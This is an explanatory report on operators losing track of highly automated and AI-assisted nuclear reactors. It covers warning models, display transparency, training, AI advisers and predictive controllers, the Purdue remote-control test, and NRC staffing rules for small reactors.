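This is less impressive than it looks, because the SAGAT scores changed so little that guessing 0.77 every time would have come within 3 percent of each one. Chen and colleagues also say they paused the simulation only twice, so it is unclear how they obtained four scores. The figures appear to be group averages, but a warning system would have to identify the individual operator who had lost track.

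The second part of the model is a neural network that predicts answers to the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire in which people rate their own awareness. Its average error was 14.3 percent for a single moment and 16.5 percent over a sequence. When the model also had to predict how factors such as stress would change, its error for those factors was about 45 percent. Even perfect predictions of SART answers would have limited value as a warning, because people who have missed something important may still rate their awareness highly.

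Chen and colleagues suggest using their model to warn in real time when an operator's awareness is declining, and to trigger extra help from automation. They acknowledge that their dataset is small, that the model may have learned the peculiarities of that dataset, and that it may not adapt to unfamiliar scenarios.

False alarms would be a problem even for a much better detector. Suppose operators have lost track of the plant in 1 of every 100 checks, and a detector classifies both good and poor awareness correctly 90 percent of the time. In 1,000 checks, it would catch 9 of the 10 real lapses but also raise 99 false alarms. If each alarm changed the level of automation, most of the changes would disrupt operators who were following the plant well.

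### Showing what automatic and passive systems are doing

Better displays can help every operator without anyone having to identify who needs help. Automation transparency is the extent to which the interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

In the earlier example of the leaking tank, a transparent display at minute 20 would show the higher makeup flow and that the controller raised it to stop the level from falling. It would also show that the flow will reach its maximum in about 20 minutes if the trend continues.

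O'Hara and Higgins report evidence that people detect automation failures better when they can easily see how the automation is behaving. Displays that combine several readings into one pattern are especially helpful, because a fault changes the pattern's shape and the operator doesn't have to compare numbers.

At the Nordic plants studied by Hurlen and colleagues, turbines start up and shut down under an automatic procedure with about 50 to 70 small steps. The research, summarized by Fernandes and colleagues, included 19 participants from five control rooms. Operators said the system sometimes surprised them when they switched it from manual to automatic. They also had trouble working out what to do when the automatic sequence stopped partway and they had to take over.

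Transparency also has drawbacks, because extra information takes time to read and messages can interrupt more important work. Fernandes and colleagues raise a more basic objection that designers who make a system explain itself still assume the machine will take over the task and leave the operator to follow along. The objection has some merit, because people can read an explanation as passively as they approve a recommendation. But it is a reason to combine transparency with other remedies rather than to abandon it, since operators will need to see what the automation is doing in any case. Transparency is also easier to achieve for a controller with fixed rules than for an AI system that gives advice.

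Passive safety features need displays as well. Dickerson and colleagues give the example of natural circulation, in which temperature differences move cooling water through the reactor without pumps. Operators don't have to control the flow, but they need to know that the water is flowing. Maintenance workers could have left a valve closed or reinstalled a part incorrectly, and there is no pump whose failure would set off an alarm.

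A useful display would show evidence of cooling, such as flow and temperatures, and the actual positions of valves, which the misleading light at Three Mile Island did not show. Dickerson and colleagues present displays for passive features as a common recommendation rather than a trial result, so it is still unknown how much these displays would improve a takeover.

### Taking manual control on purpose

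A plant can also have operators regularly do by hand what the automation normally does. This keeps their skills in use and makes them look closely at the process. NuScale's designers told O'Hara and Higgins in 2016 that they planned to do this.

O'Hara and Higgins found only one specific test of failure management, and it supports temporarily returning an automated task to the operator. In the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people without professional training flew a simulated aircraft, tracking a target and managing fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. One group always had the automatic system. A second group took over the engine monitoring for a while on a fixed schedule. A third followed the same schedule, but the automation resumed the task only if they did it poorly. When the automation later failed, monitoring was about 66 percent better after a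 period of doing the task by hand.

O'Hara and Higgins count this experiment as support for adaptive automation, but their own definition excludes changes made on a fixed schedule. The experiment is therefore better evidence for periodic manual work than for automation that responds to the operator's needs. It also measured how well people noticed a failure, so it provides little evidence of how well they would have controlled the plant afterward.

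Manual work worsens routine performance while it lasts, as it did in Idaho's 2015 experiment. A plant can reduce this risk by scheduling manual work for calm periods and for tasks where a small error does no harm. Operators would keep up their basic skills, but they would not practice finding a hidden fault or controlling a plant already in trouble.

### Training for failures

O'Hara and Higgins recommend giving operators examples of failed automation in a simulator, where they can practice safely. Operators should learn how the automation can fail, how to recognize a failure from the displays, how to switch to backup systems and how the crew's roles change when they do. For a feedwater controller, that might mean one exercise in which the controller stops, another in which its level instrument gives a wrong reading, and a third in which the controller compensates for a leak, hiding it until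 the valve is fully open.

Varied practice may also give operators a better mental model. In a 2003 study that O'Hara and Higgins describe, trainee operators ran a simulated methanol plant. Those who trained with several levels of automation understood the automation's role better than those who trained mostly by hand or mostly with high automation.

Chen and colleagues also identify training as the strongest influence on awareness in their model. This is weak support because the model incorporates experts' opinions about how important each factor is. For the same reason, the small influence of the level of automation in the model is not evidence that automation matters little.

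Operators need more than practice with procedures. In a Halden study summarized by Fernandes and colleagues, crews facing complex emergencies sometimes chose actions that the current procedure step did not call for. These choices had good consequences 67 percent of the time. Operators' own understanding of the plant is valuable when the instructions don't fit, but the remaining third of the choices show that it also needs training.

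Operators need frequent practice at handling rare events. Dickerson and colleagues cite American airport security, which mixes training images in with real luggage so that baggage screeners stay able to spot weapons they may almost never see. Showing false readings on a live control room display would be unsafe, because an operator might respond by moving a real valve. Missile defense crews are a closer model. They have too little to do most of the time and may never use the real controls in earnest, so they train on an identical system.

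Simulator time is expensive, and skills fade between sessions. Higgins and colleagues therefore recommend that the NRC's measures for testing control rooms account for loss of skill, which they currently do not. A crew that has just finished training can show that a takeover is possible, but the plant would have to test the crew again after it has spent years supervising reliable automation to find out whether it can still take over.

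## What changes when AI monitors, advises on or controls a reactor?

AI can reveal faults that a conventional controller would hide, but its mistakes can be harder to predict and more convincing. American reactor crews do not yet have to take over from AI, because plants use it mainly for documents and records.

### Where plants use AI now

IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer that year to bring AI into their operations, and that most had accepted. The article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), says that two of the main products give their output to people and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Both use large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text.

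One of these products, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), became available to the whole fleet in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), one part uses NRC guides and industry reports to answer plain-language questions, and another searches accounts of past plant events by meaning instead of keyword. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) adds that NIVA draws on private industry information, such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment. The other product, from the startup Nuclearn, helps plants with paperwork for problems ranging from a cracked sidewalk to a reactor fault.

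None of this takes operators out of the control loop, but it may affect what people know when they enter it. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors and took part in the pilot, hopes such tools will help pass on expertise. The tools will do that if staff read the old event reports and learn from them, but staff may learn less if they read only the summaries. Bainbridge's warning about the second generation of supervisors would then apply to engineers too.

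A third part of NIVA, a troubleshooting module, will come closer to operations. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, describes it as producing "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". Austin scheduled the module for the second quarter of 2026, but in August Atomic Canyon was still planning a pilot for later in the year. If a feedwater pump starts to vibrate, a tool that finds reports of similar vibration is searching records, while one that proposes slowing the pump is giving advice, even though a person still has to slow it.

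People disagree about how much AI should do in nuclear power. In Nuclear News' *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), an expert named Zhao says the industry will not let AI "take control" of reactors. But Larson (2026), in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, describes a partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy that is using AI to automate reactor control. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports on a department scientist who presented a vision of AI and nuclear power developing together. According to its headline, the government's top nuclear scientists think AI can replace people in plants. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticizes plans to use language models even for writing licensing documents.

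### Detecting faults

AI most clearly eases the out-of-the-loop problem when it is used to detect faults. A fault detector compares the plant's readings with those expected from a healthy plant. In the leaking tank example, it could flag the rising makeup flow while the level was still steady. It also helps with vigilance, because software can monitor a quiet shift without the lapses that boredom causes in people.

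Purdue University's small research reactor, PUR-1, has a digital twin, a simulation that uses the reactor's real-time measurements to make predictions. Purdue's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) reports that an algorithm tested with the twin predicted, with 99 percent accuracy, changes in how steadily the reactor produced power. A fault detector needs good predictions of normal behavior to recognize abnormal behavior, but the 99 percent figure doesn't measure how many faults such a detector would catch.

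The main danger is complacency. Suppose a crew working alone would find 60 of 100 hidden leaks in time, and a detector would find 80. If the crew keeps checking as carefully as before, and the crew and the detector miss leaks independently, only 8 leaks escape both. If the crew relies entirely on the detector, 20 escape. That is still fewer than the 40 the crew would miss alone, but the crew would be slow to suspect any of the 20. In practice, both will often miss the same leaks, because a leak that barely affects any instrument is hard for either to find.

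Some detectors are also designed to identify the fault. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes work at Argonne National Laboratory that combines a diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, with generative AI to give operators a clear explanation of what is wrong. Argonne plans to offer PRO-AID to new plants and is also interested in old ones, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*.

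A good explanation could support comprehension, which Endsley and Kiris's participants lost under automation. But it also creates a second place for errors, since it might faithfully report a wrong diagnosis or garble a correct one. An operator needs the original readings next to the explanation to catch either error.

### Recommending actions

Operators tend to process information more passively when they are given advice, whether it comes from AI or from fixed rules. A language model can also generate arguments for a wrong answer. In the earlier example of a broken steam generator tube, a failed radiation monitor causes the computer to identify generator A when the break is in B. An older system would display "A" and a procedure number. A language model could generate a paragraph that accurately reports the monitor's reading, quotes the procedure and describes a similar event at another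 plant, but still recommends isolating the intact generator.

If the crew checked that paragraph sentence by sentence, the only problem they would find is that its conclusion depends on one instrument. To test the conclusion, they have to work out what they would see if the answer were B, and then look for it. That takes the same understanding of the plant as making the diagnosis without help.

NIVA uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. This makes it easier to check what a document says, but it does not establish that the plant is in the condition the document describes. Austin's slides carry a warning that all their screenshots of NIVA show "unverified output". This is a sensible precaution, but because the warning applies to every answer, it does not help a reader find the wrong ones.

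The experiments closest to this problem, the NRC's with students and Halden's with false check marks, suggest that crews can catch bad advice if they have a quick, independent way to check it and are in the habit of doing so. But neither tested a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, so neither shows how often a crew would accept one.

As a safeguard, the crew could record their own diagnosis before they see the computer's. They would have to think about the plant, and a disagreement would give them a reason to look again. This would take extra time, as joint planning did in Endsley and Kaber's experiment, so the method suits a slow fault much better than one needing a response within a minute.

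### How a predictive controller works

Most conventional controllers are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers. They react to what has already happened, based on how far a measurement is from its target, how much error has built up over time and how fast the error is changing.

Idaho National Laboratory's ACORN, short for Autonomous Control fOr Reactor technology, also looks ahead. Its method is model predictive control, which a group described in Michigan Engineering's *Nuclear microreactor controller offers autonomous load following* (2025) has applied to a gas-cooled microreactor. Lin, Oncken and Agarwal (2023), in *Data-Driven Model Predictive Control for Temperature Management of Heat Pipe Microreactor*, set out the steps:

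1. The controller measures the reactor's present state.
2. A process model predicts what would follow from a particular sequence of control actions.
3. An optimizer looks for the sequence with the lowest cost, leaving out any that would break a limit on temperatures or on the control actions themselves.
4. The controller begins that sequence, measures the reactor again and repeats the whole process.

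The optimizer minimizes *J* = Σ *l*(*xₖ*, *uₖ*) over the next *P* steps, where *xₖ* is the predicted state at step *k*, *uₖ* is the control action and *l* is the penalty for that step. The process model *f* gives the next state, *xₖ₊₁* = *f*(*xₖ*, *uₖ*).

In an invented example, a reactor is at 50 percent power, the target is 60 percent, and the temperature must stay below 700 degrees. The quantity to minimize is the sum of the squared differences from the power target.

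| Plan | Predicted power after 1, 2 and 3 minutes | Predicted peak temperature | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60, 60, 60 | 705 | 0 |
| Moderate | 54, 58, 60 | 698 | 36 + 4 + 0 = 40 |
| Slow | 52, 54, 56 | 692 | 64 + 36 + 16 = 116 |

The fast plan scores best but would break the temperature limit, so the controller chooses the moderate one. It raises power to 54 percent, measures again and makes a new plan.

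An operator watching this might wonder why power is rising so slowly when every reading is normal. The controller is responding to a temperature it has forecast, so a display could show that forecast and the limit that ruled out the faster plan. A PID controller has no such forecast to display. Predictive control could therefore help operators with projection if designers give them access to the plan.

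### Models that learn and models that switch

ACORN uses AI mostly in its process model. A detailed physics simulation takes too long to run at every step, so Lin and colleagues used three methods to train faster substitutes on simulated data. One method, SINDYc, fits a fairly simple equation, and the other two are neural networks.

They tested these on a simulated rig with 37 heat pipes, sealed tubes that carry heat out of a core. Liquid metal evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, and a wick draws it back. Electric heaters replaced the nuclear fuel. The training data came from a single pipe, so the test also showed whether the models worked on a system different from the one they were trained on.

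Lin, Oncken and Agarwal (2025) report in *Anticipatory Control for Microreactor* that controllers with neural networks followed sharp changes in the target better than one with SINDYc. The error for hot-end temperature was 39.5 with SINDYc, 27.5 with one kind of network and 16.0 with the other. The controller can retrain its network during operation if predictions drift too far from measurements. In one test, retraining cut the average prediction error from 510 watts to 130.5.

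Retraining the controller also creates a problem for operators that this figure doesn't include. An operator who has spent months learning how the controller responds to a rise in demand may find that it responds differently after retraining. Experience improves an operator's mental model of any controller, but if the controller learns, that mental model can also go out of date.

ACORN can also handle a failed heat pipe. It compares measured temperatures with predicted ones, and if the gap matches a known kind of failure, it switches to a model trained for that failure. In simulation, the adapted controller changed its commands before a predicted breach of a temperature limit and kept power output on target. This would be valuable at a remote site, where, according to *Adaptive model predictive control for heat pipe–cooled microreactor*, repairs are difficult and users need continuous power.

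The controller also masks the failure by design, since the operator would see the right amount of power coming from a damaged reactor, just as the leaking tank showed a steady level. A second failure could then force the operator to take over without knowing about the first. Unlike an ordinary level controller, though, this one has detected the failure, so an alarm when it switches models would remove much of the danger. Lin and colleagues leave multiple heat pipe failures to future work, and the controller would have no matching model for a failure unlike any in training.

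### ACORN against a conventional controller

Agarwal compared predictive control with PID on a simplified mathematical model of PUR-1. The action horizon in the table sets how often the controller can act, with 1 allowing an action every second. The other figures are mean squared tracking errors multiplied by 1,000, with the number of actions in parentheses.

| Action horizon | PID | Predictive, SINDy model | Predictive, neural network |
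|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 (177) | 0.108 (18) | 0.612 (565) |
| 5 | 0.052 (110) | 0.120 (36) | 2,090.680 (54) |
| 10 | 0.480 (45) | 0.144 (30) | 1.281 (244) |
| 20 | 0.976 (24) | 0.637 (17) | 0.948 (132) |

When the controllers acted frequently, PID tracked the target about three times as closely as the best predictive controller, though it made ten times as many adjustments. Predictive control with the SINDy model did better when actions were less frequent. Agarwal concludes that predictive control suits slow changes, which seems right, but the result doesn't support replacing PID everywhere.

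The neural network outperformed PID only at the longest horizon, and only slightly. At a horizon of 5, its error was more than 17,000 times that of the SINDy version. Agarwal's slides describe the networks' performance as comparable when paired with a simple optimizer, and do not explain the large error. If the error figure is not a misprint, it illustrates why such a controller is hard to supervise, since an operator who had watched it work well at one setting would have no reason to expect it to fail at another.

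The comparison also did not involve operators, so it cannot show which controller's failure a person would recover from more easily. The PID controller's 177 small adjustments at least show that it is working, while the predictive controller acts 18 times and is otherwise inactive.

### The test at Purdue

In July 2026, researchers announced that they had remotely and automatically adjusted the power of PUR-1, a reactor in Indiana, from Idaho. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), computers in Idaho, the reactor and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia together calculated and delivered movements for an auxiliary control rod in real time, to smooth out small fluctuations and hold power steady. Patel (2026) covered such a demonstration that September in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote,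 Automated Power Control*.

The researchers made the first remote adjustments with a conventional digital control loop, which did not depend on AI. They then made the loop more autonomous with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. The learning model ran within a simulation of the reactor's physics. The laboratory does not mention ACORN, which Agarwal's team also plans to test on PUR-1.

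Reinforcement learning has already controlled commercial cooling systems, where *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites energy savings of 9 to 13 percent. The paper also notes that PID and predictive control still dominate in practice. A model trained with reinforcement learning may choose an action without producing a forecast that a display could show, so it can be harder to make transparent than ACORN.

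The Purdue test was kept safe by letting the automation move only the auxiliary rod and by allowing the reactor's safety systems to override it throughout. The team worked from Idaho Falls, and nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand during the adjustments. The laboratory does not say who was supervising at Purdue or what that person would have done if the connection had failed.

Mistakes are also less dangerous at PUR-1 than at a power reactor. It produces only about as much power as ten microwave ovens use, so it needs far less cooling after a shutdown. The test is good evidence that software can hold a real reactor's power steady from another state, but it did not test whether an operator could take over from the software. Purdue's researchers have in mind a future in which a distant operator is in charge of several reactors. That operator would have to work out first which reactor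 had a problem and then whether the fault was in the reactor, the AI or the link between them.

### What the industry expects

Agarwal's team asked stakeholders in 2025 about autonomous operation of advanced reactors. 13 percent were comfortable with AI as part of a plant's autonomous control system, 64 percent were not and 23 percent were unsure. Asked whether autonomous control needs AI, 34 percent said yes, 26 percent said no and 40 percent were unsure.

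These results are preliminary because Agarwal presented them on September 24, before the survey closed on October 3. The slides don't give the number of respondents, but the percentages fit a group of just under 40 people, which would mean about five were comfortable with AI. Agarwal also doesn't describe who the respondents were, so the results can't be assumed to represent the whole industry.

Another question is more revealing about takeovers. Respondents said how much people would do in each phase of operation:

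| Phase | Extensive human actions | Moderate | Limited or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Dynamic phase | 5% | 46% | 49% |
| Startup and shutdown | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Abnormal conditions | 34% | 37% | 29% |

Most respondents expected people to do little during steady operation, and many expected them to do much more when something goes wrong, which is the arrangement Bainbridge criticized. Yet respondents ranked human factors only fourth among six challenges, behind the regulatory path, cybersecurity and cost. They were wary of AI but apparently less worried about the handover from automation to people, which would be a problem even if every controller followed fixed rules.

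### How much of this is new?

Conventional automation shares many of AI's faults. A feedwater controller with a faulty level instrument does the wrong thing without indicating any uncertainty, and few operators could explain the mathematics inside a PID controller. Opaque reasoning makes takeover harder only when the operator can no longer predict what the controller will do.

A neural network's behavior outside its training data is harder to deal with. Lin and colleagues write that neural networks need validation to check that they stay accurate beyond the conditions they learned from. Testing every condition is impossible even for a small network. Ten inputs with only ten values each give 10 billion combinations, which would take more than 300 years to test at one a second. Faster simulation helps, but the network could still behave badly between two tested values. A fixed rule can also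 fail in conditions its designers didn't consider, but engineers can usually read the rule and work out where it would fail.

Persuasive wrong advice is the newest of these problems, and better AI will not simply remove it. As language models improve, they will make fewer mistakes, but by Bainbridge's argument crews will then be less prepared for the mistakes that remain. Those may also be the hardest for a person to spot. An improved AI adviser could still make a plant safer overall.

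### Keeping AI inside conventional limits

The usual proposal is to let AI adjust the plant within a range and leave protection to simpler systems. Chris Ritter of Idaho National Laboratory said of the Purdue test that the reactor's safety controls "always have the final say in this experiment". This arrangement extends the separation between control and protection that American plants already have.

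A predictive controller still needs a separate protection system, because the controller's own limits apply to predictions. In the earlier example, if the process model wrongly predicted a peak of 698 degrees for the fast plan, the controller would choose that plan and the temperature would reach 705. A separate protection system would respond to the measured temperature.

Designers can also restrict how far and how fast AI may act. For example, if a simple limiter let the AI move power only between 90 and 100 percent, by at most 1 percentage point a minute, an AI that failed completely would need at least ten minutes to cross that range and could go no further. Besides improving safety, this would give the crew a known minimum time to notice the failure and take over.

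But an AI that stays within its permitted range can still seriously harm an operator's understanding of the reactor. It could mask a leak or a failed heat pipe for hours, and the crew might learn of the fault only when the protection system tripped the reactor.

ACORN already calculates the gap between predicted and measured temperatures, which could give the operators an earlier warning. A designer could show that gap on the control room display and set an alarm on it. If the gap kept growing, the AI could pass control to a conventional controller while the plant was still within its limits. The operators would then be supervising a controller whose behavior they could predict, and they would have time to find out what had changed.

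## Can a reactor be designed so that nobody needs to take over?

Engineers can probably design some small reactors so that nobody has to take over in the first hours or days after an accident. With passive cooling, a crew that had lost track of the plant's condition would have days instead of minutes to catch up. But people still have to maintain the safety features, recognize conditions that nobody planned for and eventually repair the plant.

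### The argument for unattended operation

Advocates of running small reactors with little or no supervision argue roughly as follows:

1. Inherent and passive safety features can keep these reactors safe after an accident without prompt human action.
2. Small reactors earn too little to pay for large crews.
3. People who watch a reactor that almost never needs them are not really vigilant.
4. Designers should therefore judge a reactor by how well the whole system performs, not by how aware its operators are.

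An inherent safety feature comes from the reactor's materials and physics. For example, some fuels produce less power as they get hotter, so the reactor limits its own power.

*Envisioning 21st Century Mixed-Initiative Operations for Energy Systems* makes most of this argument. It compares reactor operators to system administrators, who are responsible for a computer network but don't watch it all day. The paper limits the proposal to small modular reactors and microreactors, while very large plants would keep their vigilant crews. Microreactors in particular would first have to demonstrate that they can run with minimal oversight.

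The third step is close to Bainbridge's view of monitoring, but Bainbridge concluded that highly automated plants need to invest more in their operators. *Envisioning 21st Century Mixed-Initiative Operations* concludes that it is misguided to post operators in a control room when the plant needs no action 99.9 percent of the time. The remaining 0.1 percent is almost nine hours a year, and the case for unattended operation depends on what happens in those hours. A person on call is enough if the reactor needs someone to schedule a delivery, but a person called in to find a hidden fault will arrive knowing very little about the plant's condition.

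### What a crew costs

Oncken, Chwasz and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors* that traditional on-site staffing costs too much for reactors at mines, oil and gas sites and isolated communities. Fuel is expensive to deliver to these places and highly trained staff are expensive to post there, but the paper gives no figures.

A rough calculation shows why size matters so much. Keeping one control room position filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five people once holidays, illness and training are included. If each person costs $200,000 a year, the position costs $1 million a year. The table assumes each plant produces 90 percent of its maximum annual output.

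| Plant | Electricity a year (megawatt-hours) | Cost of one position per megawatt-hour | Cost of three positions per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactor, 1,000 megawatts | 7,884,000 | $0.13 | $0.38 |
| Small modular reactor, 300 megawatts | 2,365,200 | $0.42 | $1.27 |
| Microreactor, 5 megawatts | 39,420 | $25.37 | $76.10 |
| Ten such microreactors sharing a crew | 394,200 | $2.54 | $7.61 |

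On these assumptions, a three-person crew hardly affects the price of power from a large reactor but could make a microreactor uneconomic. The economic case for removing operators is much weaker for the 300-megawatt reactor. For microreactors, sharing a crew achieves most of the saving, so the economic argument supports operating a fleet remotely more than it supports having no operators.

Control room operators account for only part of a plant's staffing costs. The plant also needs maintenance workers, guards and emergency staff, and a remote control center may need its own physical and computer security.

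### Three operators for twelve reactors

NuScale has the best-known small crew, with three operators running up to twelve reactor modules from one control room. If every module had its own crew of three, the plant would need 36 operators on each shift. At $1 million a year for each position, the shared control room saves about $33 million a year.

In *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*, a report for Sweden's nuclear regulator, Blackett, Olson and Langerak Tottie (2026) compare NuScale's position with estimates by Hartmann and colleagues. Hartmann and colleagues think one operator could handle three to five reactors during normal operation, one or two during startup, shutdown or refueling, and only one during an accident.

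By these estimates, three operators can supervise 9 to 15 undisturbed reactors, so twelve is reasonable. But if an accident at one reactor occupies one operator, the other two can supervise only 6 to 10 of the remaining 11. An earthquake or the loss of the power grid could disturb all twelve at once.

NuScale maintains that three operators are enough even when the workload is high. This is compatible with the position of Hartmann and colleagues if an accident in a NuScale module demands much less of the crew than they assume. NuScale states that its design needs no operator action for 72 hours after any design-basis event, meaning any accident the designers had to plan for. The small crew therefore depends on the passive features as well as on the operators' ability to divide their attention.

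Bringing in extra staff is another option, but Blackett and colleagues warn that newcomers need time to understand the situation before they can help. The 72 hours available would normally be enough.

### What happens after 72 hours?

SMART, the Korean design, can also remove its decay heat for 72 hours without operators. GE Hitachi makes a similar claim for its BWRX-300 after design-basis accidents and says some of the equipment can keep working for up to seven days.

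Decay heat continues after three days. A standard approximation gives it as a fraction of full power, 0.062 × (*t*^−0.2 − (*t* + *T*)^−0.2), where *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown and *T* is the number of seconds the reactor ran before shutdown. The table shows the results for two reactors that have each run for a year. At full power, the larger one produces 900 megawatts of heat, enough for about 300 megawatts of electricity, and the smaller one produces 100 kilowatts of heat.

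| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Larger reactor | Smaller reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 9 megawatts | 1 kilowatt |
| 3 days | 0.3% | 2.9 megawatts | 320 watts |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 1.2 megawatts | 130 watts |

After three days, the smaller reactor gives off about as much heat as three people at rest, which its surroundings may be able to absorb indefinitely. The larger one still produces almost 3 megawatts, so if its cooling depends on a water pool, someone may have to refill it. The first premise of the argument is therefore much stronger for the smallest reactors than for small modular reactors in general.

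Blackett and colleagues also caution that the 72-hour claims mean only that the safety analysis does not depend on human action after an accident, not that operators will do nothing. Operators will probably still check that the passive systems have started and that the cooling pools hold enough water, and they will have to intervene if a system fails or the accident is worse than the designers planned for.

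### Errors made before the accident

People can disable a passive feature long before anyone needs it. Blackett and colleagues give the example of workers who isolate a safety system for a test and forget to reconnect it. Analysts of human error have concentrated on mistakes people make when responding to accidents, but Blackett and colleagues expect mistakes in maintenance and testing to matter more in small modular reactors, because operators will have fewer chances to compensate for them.

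Suppose equipment faults would disable a passive cooling system in 10 of every million accidents. Suppose also that maintenance workers leave an essential valve closed after one in every 1,000 jobs, and that later checks catch nine of every ten such mistakes. The valve would then be closed in 100 of every million accidents, so a forgotten valve would be ten times as likely as an equipment fault to disable the cooling.

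Operators who understood the plant well might discover the problem and restore cooling nine times out of ten, reducing the 110 failures to 11. If they were out of practice and succeeded only half the time, 55 would remain. These numbers are invented, and all of these failures would be rare, but the example illustrates how a good crew can be valuable even when the safety analysis doesn't rely on operator action.

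A second cooling system helps only if workers don't make the same mistake on both. Designers can do better by making the mistake difficult, for example with a valve that locks open or an interlock that prevents the reactor from starting while the valve is closed. These protections don't depend on anyone's awareness during an accident, so they fit the case for unattended operation, but they only work against mistakes the designer anticipated.

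### Recognizing what nobody planned for

Automation responds to the conditions its designers expected, so someone may still have to recognize an unexpected one. Morrow and Hughes Green, human factors specialists at the NRC, warn in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026) that the familiar loss of awareness and skill under automation may be greater in advanced reactors.

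Operators of a highly autonomous plant may be able to do little more than shut the reactor down, or they may be expected to step in when something unanticipated happens. The first role is much less demanding for operators who are out of the loop, because shutting down an unfamiliar plant is far easier than diagnosing it. A designer who wants to avoid the out-of-the-loop problem should aim for a plant that is safe whenever an operator shuts it down and stays safe for as long as possible afterward.

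Idaho National Laboratory's study of an advanced sodium-cooled reactor described the second kind. According to Blackett and colleagues, the researchers started with an old experimental reactor that was normally controlled by hand and worked out what the crew of a modern version would do. In one scenario, water leaks into the sodium, which can cause a fire or a hydrogen explosion. Operators of the old reactor had to shut it down, drain the sodium and order an evacuation themselves. The researchers expected the modern plant to do all three automatically.

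They concluded that operators would take far fewer control actions and monitor more systems. But if the automation failed completely, they would have had people take over every control function needed to make the reactor safe.

Passive cooling makes this kind of takeover less dangerous by giving the crew more time. If water is circulating too slowly through a shut-down reactor, the crew might have days to work out whether a valve is closed or a flow meter is wrong. But a crew told to expect no problems for 72 hours could easily accept the first plausible explanation for a strange reading.

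### What American rules require

The NRC's new 10 CFR Part 53 rules allow for plants whose safety does not depend on operators. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported that the NRC completed the rules in March 2026, more than a year before the legal deadline. According to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, they took effect on April 29, and companies can choose whether to use them.

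Part 53 divides plants into two types. An interaction-dependent-mitigation facility may need its operators to help control an accident, while a self-reliant-mitigation facility does not. The text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets five conditions for calling a plant self-reliant:

- It meets the safety criteria for accidents without counting on human action.
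- A systematic risk assessment reaches the same conclusion.
- The function allocation assigns no necessary safety function to people.
- Credible human errors cannot disable the safety features, and equipment failures do not credibly require manual operation.
- The plant needs no important human actions as an additional layer of defense.

In theory, the condition on human errors answers the objection about maintenance. A designer could meet the condition with inherent safety features or with engineered protection such as the valve interlock. Its effect in practice depends largely on which mistakes the designer and the NRC consider credible.

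The two types of plant have different requirements for operators:

| | Interaction-dependent | Self-reliant |
|---|---|---|
| License | The NRC licenses each operator for six years | A general license covers anyone the plant employs and qualifies for the job |
| Examinations | The NRC approves the initial exams, and operators are tested again at least every 24 months | The plant runs its own program, which the NRC approves |
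| Staffing | Enough people to maintain safety functions, supported by human factors analysis | Enough people to monitor fueled reactors continually |
| Shutdown | Operators can shut the reactor down immediately from where they are | The same |

Part 53 does not allow a fueled commercial reactor to run with nobody watching it. Even a self-reliant plant must have someone responsible for it at all times, so on-call staff alone are not enough. The operator must be able to shut down the reactor from where they work, but the rule does not specify where that must be. Automation may raise and lower power to follow demand without an operator monitoring each change, provided an automatic system or an operator can reject unsafe requests to change power.

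Both types of plant must follow current human factors principles wherever people support safety. The designer has to explain how people, automation, active equipment, passive features and inherent characteristics share the safety functions. The NRC staff's function allocation review covered these choices. Displays must show the actual position of valves such as relief valves. Even in a plant that can stay safe without operator action, operators need access to an engineer who knows the plant, in case they meet a situation that their procedures and training don't cover.

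The type of plant also affects how closely the NRC examines the operators' role. The NRC's draft guidance, *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2024), anticipates designs with no licensed operators and no human actions in the safety analysis. Applications for designs that depend little on people may concentrate on showing that the human role is limited. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but the plants where operators intervene least may also provide the least evidence of how well they would intervene.

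### What may change next

The NRC's proposed Part 57, published in May 2026 as *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), would go further for microreactors. Morrow and Hughes Green described it as still under development in July. According to an NRC summary, applicants could include features for off-site or autonomous operation, with staffing and qualifications adjusted to the operators' smaller role. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. Based on the figures used earlier, having one operator for a fleet could affect a microreactor's finances more than any other change to staffing rules.

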